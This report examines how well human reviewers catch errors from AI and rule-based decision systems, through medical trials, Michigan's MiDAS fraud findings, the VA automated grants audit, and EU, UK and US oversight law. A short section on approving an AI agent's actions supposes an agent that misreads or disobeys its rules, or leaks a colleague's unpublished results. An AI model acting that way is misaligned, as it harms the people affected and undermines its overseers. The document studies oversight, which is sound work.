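Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. They do not predict how many errors radiologists would make with a working tool in a hospital.

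Doctors did better in an experiment that made them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA and the medical sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

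Chanda and colleagues also isolated the decisions in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 64.6% of these, which is much better than blind deference, but they still gave it up about one time in three. When the physician had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 64.3% of decisions.

Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that no source supported CORA's. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who were already half convinced by CORA's answer may have read its sources generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Relying on the sources was also sensible most of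 the time. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians rating them found a supportive source, and on 65.8% of the rest.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial that compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologists' accuracy suffered after AI assistance in 32 observations, and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm caused by adopting a wrong AI output. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 model errors, because a pathologist can also get a case wrong both with and without the AI.

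In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported content, in 6.5% of a language model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of them, and the cardiologists and model together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure excludes any hallucinations that all the cardiologists missed.

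Even when a doctor does better with AI, the two together may do no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials with this pattern, including one by Everett and colleagues from 2026. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering many kinds of task, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A hospital may still want a doctor to review the AI's output for other reasons, such as so that someone can hear a patient's objection.

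### Why the results differ

A reviewer can correct a system more easily if they have information it lacks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice as evidence that oversight can work. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call screeners at a child welfare agency whose software had displayed some wrong risk scores, and found that the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. A screener hears what the caller alleges, and can notice that a low score makes no sense for a call about serious injuries. The professionals in the hiring experiment had no such extra information. In interviews, they said their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them no way to do.

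The order of work may matter as well, because a doctor who has already written down an answer can compare it with the AI's. The dermatologists, who answered before they saw the AI's answer, resisted wrong advice more often than the radiologists, who could see the AI's suggestion while they rated mammograms. But the two experiments also differed in task, system and participants, so the difference cannot be attributed to the order alone.

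Experiments also differ in how common the system's errors are. Researchers made half the recommendations wrong in the Pakistani trial and 30% of them wrong in the main part of the mammogram experiment, while the pathology model was wrong in 2.3% of observations. Studies with only a few dozen doctors need many errors to produce a measurable result, but a high error rate makes the results hard to apply to ordinary work. Reviewers who see an error in every second case might become suspicious and catch more than they would in practice, since they might stop looking if only one case in fifty had an error.

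Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola describes his experiments with systems that provide direct answers. People relied on these systems more over time and became less able to detect even obvious errors when the systems later gave incorrect guidance. However, reviewers have few errors to miss when a system is rarely wrong. The pathologists' 12 harmful adoptions were 10% of the model's errors but only 0.2% of all observations.

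Errors are also harder to catch when checking takes a lot of work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output gets harder to verify independently, and that junior and non-specialist staff agree more often with wrong outputs. This is awkward for organisations because less experienced staff may also benefit most from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the improvement.

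Finally, in most experiments, disagreeing with the system has few drawbacks for the reviewer. A doctor in a trial does not have to explain a delay to a manager or keep up with a queue. Spatola argues that under time pressure and productivity targets, relying on the system becomes socially and cognitively rational, especially when the drawbacks of questioning it outweigh the benefits the reviewer expects. If he is right, experiments without these pressures may overstate how often reviewers in a busy office catch mistakes, although his article gives no figures for the size of the effect.

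### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Explanations have often failed to stop people from following bad recommendations. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The Parliament Magazine's article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The professionals in the hiring experiment could see how much each characteristic, including gender, had contributed to an applicant's grade, but they still followed the biased models as often as the fair ones.

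Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that helps explain these results. It found that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. A benefit reviewer could quickly check an explanation that points to one deposit on a bank statement, but a list of twenty weighted factors would probably take longer to assess than the claim itself.

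CORA's citations show that an explanation can both help and hinder reviewers. When a physician had been wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted its answer in 76.9% of decisions if a source seemed to support it and in 34% if none did. But when CORA was wrong, physicians were also much less likely to resist its answer if a source seemed to support it. An organisation that judged the citations only by their effect on average accuracy would miss this risk.

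Warnings about particular outputs look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

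The doctors received both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging scores from three language models of different families. Such models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but they could miss ChatGPT's own mistakes if they make the same ones. A benefits office that wanted to copy the method would have to test it on its own system's real errors and find a second source of judgement that does not fail on the same cases.

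Trials have not yet settled how much it helps to require reviewers to make their own judgement first. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, so they had no group for comparison. Everett and colleagues compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second, and both arrangements improved diagnosis relative to conventional resources. However, this overall improvement does not show whether doctors who went first caught more of the AI's errors.

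The effect of training is equally uncertain. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done even worse without the course.

The medical trials used planted errors to measure doctors' performance, which supports using planted errors to test reviewers. The trials did not examine whether regular planted errors keep reviewers alert in their daily work. They also did not compare one reviewer with two, so they give no estimate of the effect of adding a second. An organisation that regularly plants errors or adds a second reviewer should treat the change as an experiment, for example by introducing it in some teams before others and re-examining a random sample of cases from both groups.

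### Michigan's fraud findings

Some real-world evidence comes from Michigan's unemployment agency, which used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud and assess penalties between October 2013 and August 2015. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not a learned model. A federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

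According to the court, MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. A claimant who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, automatically received a finding of intentional fraud. Claimants who did answer could get the same finding by ticking certain boxes, even if they also indicated they had not meant to give false information. The program could not determine what a claimant had intended. MiDAS then issued the notices and started to collect the debt.

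The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined these fraud findings and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. The computer alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and then referred them to investigators, and the agency reversed 44% of the findings in that group.

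Some sources also give a figure of 93% for the computer-only cases. It comes from a first, partial review of about 22,000 cases, which the agency made public in December 2016, according to the Associated Press (2017). The 85% figure comes from the completed review, which covered more cases.

The investigators may not have halved the error rate. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, so they may have received a different mix. Both percentages also leave out every flag that an investigator dismissed, because a dismissed flag never became a fraud finding. Suppose that 85% of the flags the investigators received were wrong, and that they never dismissed a correct one. They would have had to dismiss about 86% of the wrong flags to end up with 44% of their findings wrong. If only 44% of their flags were wrong to begin with, they may have dismissed none. The reversal rates therefore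 don't show whether the investigators caught most of the wrong flags or none of them.

The 44% shows that a person's involvement did not guarantee a sound finding. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's interim report on 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, explains why so many of these findings failed. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including weeks when they truthfully reported no work.

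A careful investigator who applied this method would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and got new information, and in 7.5% it considered information that had arrived after the original decision. Most of the failures therefore came more from the rule and the available evidence than from investigators' inattention.

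A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. For most reversals in the final review, the agency said people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud. It also reversed wage-averaging cases by default unless an employer supplied weekly figures, so some of the reversed findings may have been correct.

"Human involvement" could also mean very little. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency described cases with human involvement as those that included work by its staff and contact with the claimant. According to court records, a witness for the agency reviewed the file of Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who sued, and concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings against her. But the status changes in her file were marked "batch", the label for an automatic step, and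 happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

An examiner opened the investigation into another plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo. More than a year later, the agency used MiDAS to find that she had committed fraud, on the grounds that she had not answered the questionnaire. The agency demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Although an examiner had been involved, the court's account gives no sign that anyone asked whether she had meant to deceive the agency.

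Staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the computer. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions to an examiner instead of deciding alone. But under its proposal, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, though not to agree with it. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh for claimants. That hesitation was one of the few things that might have led a reviewer to a different judgement from the computer's.

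### Approving the actions of an AI agent

AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with limited supervision, are even harder to review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving every action would take up most of the time she hoped to save, but if she only looks at patterns afterwards, she may discover too late that the agent has revealed a colleague's unpublished results. Harm can also build up over many actions that each looked acceptable.

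Organisations can easily record how often people approve an agent's requests, but the approval rate depends heavily on what the agent asks about. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a day, 190 to read files and 10 to send emails outside the company. Its user refuses five of the emails and approves everything else, so the approval rate is 97.5%. The company then lets the agent read files without asking. The user makes the same decisions about the emails, but the approval rate falls to 50%.

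A change in the approval rate for one type of request can be a reason to investigate. If the approval rate for outside emails rises from 50% to 95% as the number of requests doubles, the agent may have improved or the user may have stopped reading the requests. As with override rates, the organisation can find out which happened only by having the decisions checked independently.

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human work to before and after the agent acts. The user would set rules, limits and values in advance and specify when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards she would inspect the logs and revise the rules. This could leave her with fewer, more important requests to review, but she would still need to catch mistakes. She could write a bad rule, the agent could misinterpret or disobey a good one, and she could miss the failure in the logs.

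## What does the law require of the organisation?

The main European, British and American rules on automated decisions require organisations to involve people who can intervene, but none sets a minimum share of errors those people must catch. The rules' start dates also differ widely. As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems are a year away, while the EU's data protection rule on automated decisions has applied since 2018.

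### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these systems by area of use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names recruitment, creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance, and the annex also covers eligibility for public benefits. A system can still count as high-risk when a person formally makes the final decision. For employment decisions, the European Commission's draft guidance looks at how much the system actually influences the outcome, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

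The Act applies to deployers in the EU, and to deployers elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. It therefore does not cover DWP's models for British claims.

Some automation also falls outside the AI Act. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. This would probably exclude a flag for savings above £16,000, and might have excluded Michigan's MiDAS. But the Act can still cover systems built on written rules rather than machine learning, because a list of AI system types added in 2026 includes expert and knowledge-based systems.

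### What the provider builds and what the deployer staffs

*Article 14* (European Commission) is mainly about the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For a benefits model, the provider could build in a check that prevents an approval from being recorded until the reviewer has opened the claimant's documents, and could specify that the deployer limit the number of cases per hour.

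Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of the available tools;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
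- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

A provider can satisfy this list even if the deployer's staff never override anything. The item on automation bias is particularly weak, because being aware of a bias does not remove it. Even the doctors in the Pakistani trial, who had been trained in AI, scored lower when the advice they received was wrong.

*Article 26* (European Commission) requires the deployer to assign oversight to staff who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. Other paragraphs cover monitoring, logs and serious incidents.

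These requirements overlap with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Authority gives a reviewer causal power, and competence and training provide part of epistemic access. Article 26(2) does not mention time, workload or the reviewer's incentives, although "support" could cover them. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with 43 seconds for a ten-minute check lacks the necessary support. The deployer could reply that Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The duty does not apply yet, so regulators and courts have not settled the point.

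Deployers as well as vendors are responsible for oversight, both in law and in practice, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). A provider can make oversight possible, but the deployer decides who reviews decisions, how long they have, and how managers measure their productivity. The law firm therefore advises buyers to test a product's controls against their own planned workflow before signing the contract. Some deployers assume that all this is the vendor's job, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

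One training duty already applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy. *AI In HR* describes this as a duty to ensure adequate literacy, but the wording has been weaker since July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

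### Two people for a biometric match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people by comparing their faces or other traits with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium camera matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, two members of staff would each have to check the match before anyone turned the visitor away.

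The two-person rule in Article 14(5) does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are likely users of this technology, so the exception could remove the second check where a false match does the most damage. The rule also does not stop the second person from knowing what the first concluded, which could influence their judgement. The Act has no equivalent rule for decisions about benefits, loans or jobs, where one overseer can be enough.

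### The rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to make the assessment.

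The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they could suffer. It must also describe how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including its arrangements for complaints. It then sends the results to the national body that enforces the Act (the market surveillance authority) and updates the assessment if the facts change. It can reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law may already require.

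An accurate assessment for the benefits office with two reviewers would have to state that most cases get no full check, and writing this down might prompt a manager to change the staffing. However, Article 27 requires the organisation to describe the oversight but not to show that the reviewers catch errors. The authority receives the assessment but does not have to approve it before the system goes live.

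### When the high-risk duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 14, 26 and 27 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), published on 3 December 2026, gives the same dates.

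The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The new dates will not move automatically if standards are late again. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the EU has published the first harmonised standard under the Act, and that providers who follow it are presumed to comply. It covers quality management, so providers still have to work out for themselves what effective oversight under Article 14 requires.

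For AI in regulated products, the Commission may also limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives at least equivalent protection. It must adopt the detailed rules by August 2027.

If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before its application date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private organisations have no such deadline. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. For example, a bank could start using a credit model in 2029 without any of these duties if the provider had first sold that model in 2027 and had not significantly changed its design.

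### When is a decision "solely automated"?

The bank would still have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit or ending a benefit can have such effects. Article 22 covers systems that use fixed rules as well as learned models.

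Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person has the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid these limits just by putting a person at the end of the process. Someone who routinely applies a system's output without actually influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. DLA Piper reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, has consistently taken this view.

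The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the rule to Uber in April 2023, after drivers challenged the company's decisions to deactivate their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

The two reviewers in the benefits example are a harder case, and a court could decide either way. They override 68 recommendations a day, so they clearly influence the results, but they cannot consider all the relevant data in 43 seconds. If the court found their involvement meaningful, the decisions would fall outside Article 22. This would be true even though the reviewers leave more errors than the system would alone, because the test is whether a person took a real part in the decision.

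The EU may change the wording of Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to let organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. Member states agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 still applies.

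### A score that another firm relies on

Often one organisation produces a score and another makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked about the data behind her score, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

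The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If the score counted only as preparation, the person would be left without an explanation of it, because the agency would say that it had decided nothing and the lender would never have seen the calculation.

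SCHUFA and similar agencies therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just because a bank employee formally signs the refusal. The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not prove strong reliance, because a lender that assessed income, debts and payment history independently would also refuse most people with low scores if the scores were accurate. Comparing applicants with similar files but different scores would give better evidence. If the lender's decisions followed the scores in those cases, the scores would be largely determining the decisions.

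The judgment could also apply outside credit, for example to a company that ranks job applicants for employers. But it concerns the meaning of "decision" in data protection law, and does not set out how a bank should organise a good review.

### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version, the rule on automated decisions. Under the new provisions, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

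The test for meaningful human involvement has changed less than its consequences. An organisation can now make significant decisions by purely automated means on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, if it tells people about the decisions and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Whether a human was meaningfully involved now mostly determines whether the organisation owes people these safeguards, but it used to often determine whether the decision was allowed at all. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data, which many benefit claims contain.

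The ICO had already developed its own test of meaningful review under the old law. According to Pinsent Masons' *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*, it expected reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider all the input data, and take additional factors into account. It held senior leaders and data scientists responsible for meaningful review, as well as the reviewers themselves. In its hiring example, a manager considers only the successful candidate, which shows that an employer has to apply the test separately to its rejections.

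In DWP's trial, choosing a claim for review may not count as a significant decision under the law, even though it burdens the claimant, but stopping the payment almost certainly does. An official who decides only whether to stop the payment could therefore satisfy the law without looking at why the model selected the claim.

### State rules in the United States

Several American states have written rules for particular decisions, often in health insurance. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer can refuse a claim or a prior authorisation (advance agreement to cover a treatment) as not medically necessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including an AI model, a fixed rule or a junior colleague.

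Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions.

Both laws focus on refusals and leave insurers free to automate approvals. Neither sets a minimum time for a review, so an insurer could give a medical director too many cases to judge each one independently. Federal law governs employers' self-funded health plans, so state insurance law mostly does not apply to them.

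California's privacy regulator has a more general rule on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rule applies only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside the rule, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

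| Rule | What it asks of the person or the organisation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A system that people can oversee; overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence on the decision, or else one of three exceptions | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Meaningful involvement, or else safeguards | In force |
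| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director's individual review and independent judgement before a denial | In force |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed professional's decision on medical necessity | In force |
| California privacy regulations | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of relevant information, and authority to change the decision | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |

### Ben Green's objection

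Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that laws of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, because they struggle to judge a system's advice and correct its errors. He also found that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems, since an agency can adopt a controversial tool by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. If the person misses them, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

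*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticises Article 14 for relying on oversight to mitigate risks without evidence that oversight works.

Green proposes placing the burden on the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and produce empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

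Defenders of mandatory oversight can reply that a legal duty changes what an organisation has to do and prove. IAPP's article on evidence gaps, written when the duties were still due in August 2026, argues that deployers will be judged on whether they can show how they use and monitor each system and escalate problems with it. The AI Act lets authorities fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 26. The organisation is liable for this fine, not the reviewer, which makes it harder to use the reviewer as a moral crumple zone. The GDPR worked in the same way in the Uber case, where the company claimed that people had been involved and lost because it could not prove that they had done enough.

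The legal texts support each side on different points. Green's worry about legitimacy applies well to Article 22 of the GDPR, because meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the rule. An organisation therefore gains legally by adding a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer reduces errors. British law has the same exclusion, though it matters less now.

This worry applies less to the AI Act. Under Article 14(2), oversight should address risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data quality. A provider cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate high-risk system on the grounds that somebody will check it. DLA Piper similarly concludes that frequent manual intervention may be a reason for deployers to reconsider the system, and that oversight should not become a permanent workaround.

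Article 27 partly meets Green's proposal. It requires some deployers to assess the risks in advance and describe their oversight, and public authorities must put a summary of the findings in an EU database. But it does not require evidence that the oversight works, or anyone's approval. It also has weaker legal backing than Article 26, because the Act's list of fines omits it and national law sets the penalty.

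Green's claim about human ability is too broad if it means that reviewers never help, because the child welfare screeners, who had extra information, did help. Under his proposal, an agency with such reviewers could present evidence that they help. The laws mostly do not require this evidence. The EU guidelines and California's privacy regulations come closest, because under both the reviewer should consider relevant information beyond the output.

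The pre-launch test in his remedy can overstate how well reviewers will do after months of mostly correct outputs, so the agency would have to repeat it. The remedy also requires democratic approval, which has no obvious equivalent for a private bank or employer. A regulator could still demand evidence by reading "necessary competence" and "necessary support" in Article 26(2) as requiring deployers to measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch in the time they have. It won't be clear whether any regulator will do this until at least December 2027, when the duty first applies.

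## What can a person do when the decision about them is wrong?

Suppose a benefits office in an EU country stops a woman's payments because its automated system has matched her with someone else's savings account. To put this right, she first has to learn that the office used such a system. She then needs reasons specific enough to respond to, a way to contest the decision, and money to live on while she waits. Someone with authority must decide the case afresh, and the office must correct the false match so that her payments do not stop again next month. She may also need compensation for losses such as a late-rent fee.

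Each of these protections depends on the ones before it. For example, if the office never mentions the savings account, she cannot reply that it belongs to somebody else, and her right to contest the decision is of little use.

### Notice and reasons

Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell people if it makes solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. This duty may not apply if an official was meaningfully involved, so the woman might hear nothing about the match. From December 2027, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will partly close this gap by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes a decision about them or helps to make it. But a match that follows fixed rules may not count as AI under the Act, in which case she would still depend on the GDPR and national law.

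A person who knows about the system may still not know what it got wrong. In a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how much an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she failed the agency's automated credit check. The refusal was hard to understand because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

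In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to a woman's data. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not easily follow either. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The court added in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

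The woman in the example could do little with a letter that said only that her savings were above the limit. If the office told her that it had matched her by name and date of birth to an account at a particular bank, she could ask the bank to confirm that the account was not hers.

An organisation cannot avoid explaining a decision just by claiming a trade secret. The CJEU held that the organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

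The right to an explanation is less clear when a person makes the decision with a system's help. Metikoš (2023) compares two answers in the legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, while the Austrian data protection authority in 2020 granted a request to explain a decision that was not solely automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian answer because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes.

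Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this difficulty for some systems. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses in Annex III, but the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Like the high-risk duties, Article 86 probably won't help anyone before December 2027. It gives people only an explanation, so they need another law to get the decision changed.

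### What a defective notice does

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans who died because of their military service. Since May 2020, its Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) has used an automated system for some of these claims. The system extracts data from scanned documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules. It can grant a claim without anyone looking at it, but claims it cannot grant go to staff.

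The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), which audits it independently, examined a sample of 160 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. In most cases the evidence supported the grant. But none of the 160 decisions listed the evidence properly, according to VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). VA OIG estimated that at least 8,000 of that year's roughly 8,100 automated grants had legal or procedural defects.

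The notices for at least 7,000 decisions also left out the favourable findings, which are facts that VA has accepted in the survivor's favour, such as that the death resulted from military service. These findings bind future decision-makers unless there is a clear and unmistakable error. The findings section of the letters typically referred survivors to a generic attachment about the legal criteria. If an official later questioned a widow's marriage, her letter would not show her that VA had already accepted it.

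A defective notice can also make it harder for a survivor whose claim succeeded to notice that the payment is wrong. VA OIG found that the system sometimes set the wrong start date or left out an extra payment for survivors who needed a caregiver. A widow could check her start date against the date VA received her claim, but the letters typically left that date out and described the evidence in phrases such as "The application".

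VA OIG estimated that at least 2% of the grants led to overpayments or underpayments, totalling at least $2.7 million. These are cautious lower limits, because only nine sampled cases had such an error. The central estimates were 418 decisions and $6.7 million. VA OIG did not measure how many survivors would have challenged a payment if they had received a better letter, so the harm from the notices themselves is unknown.

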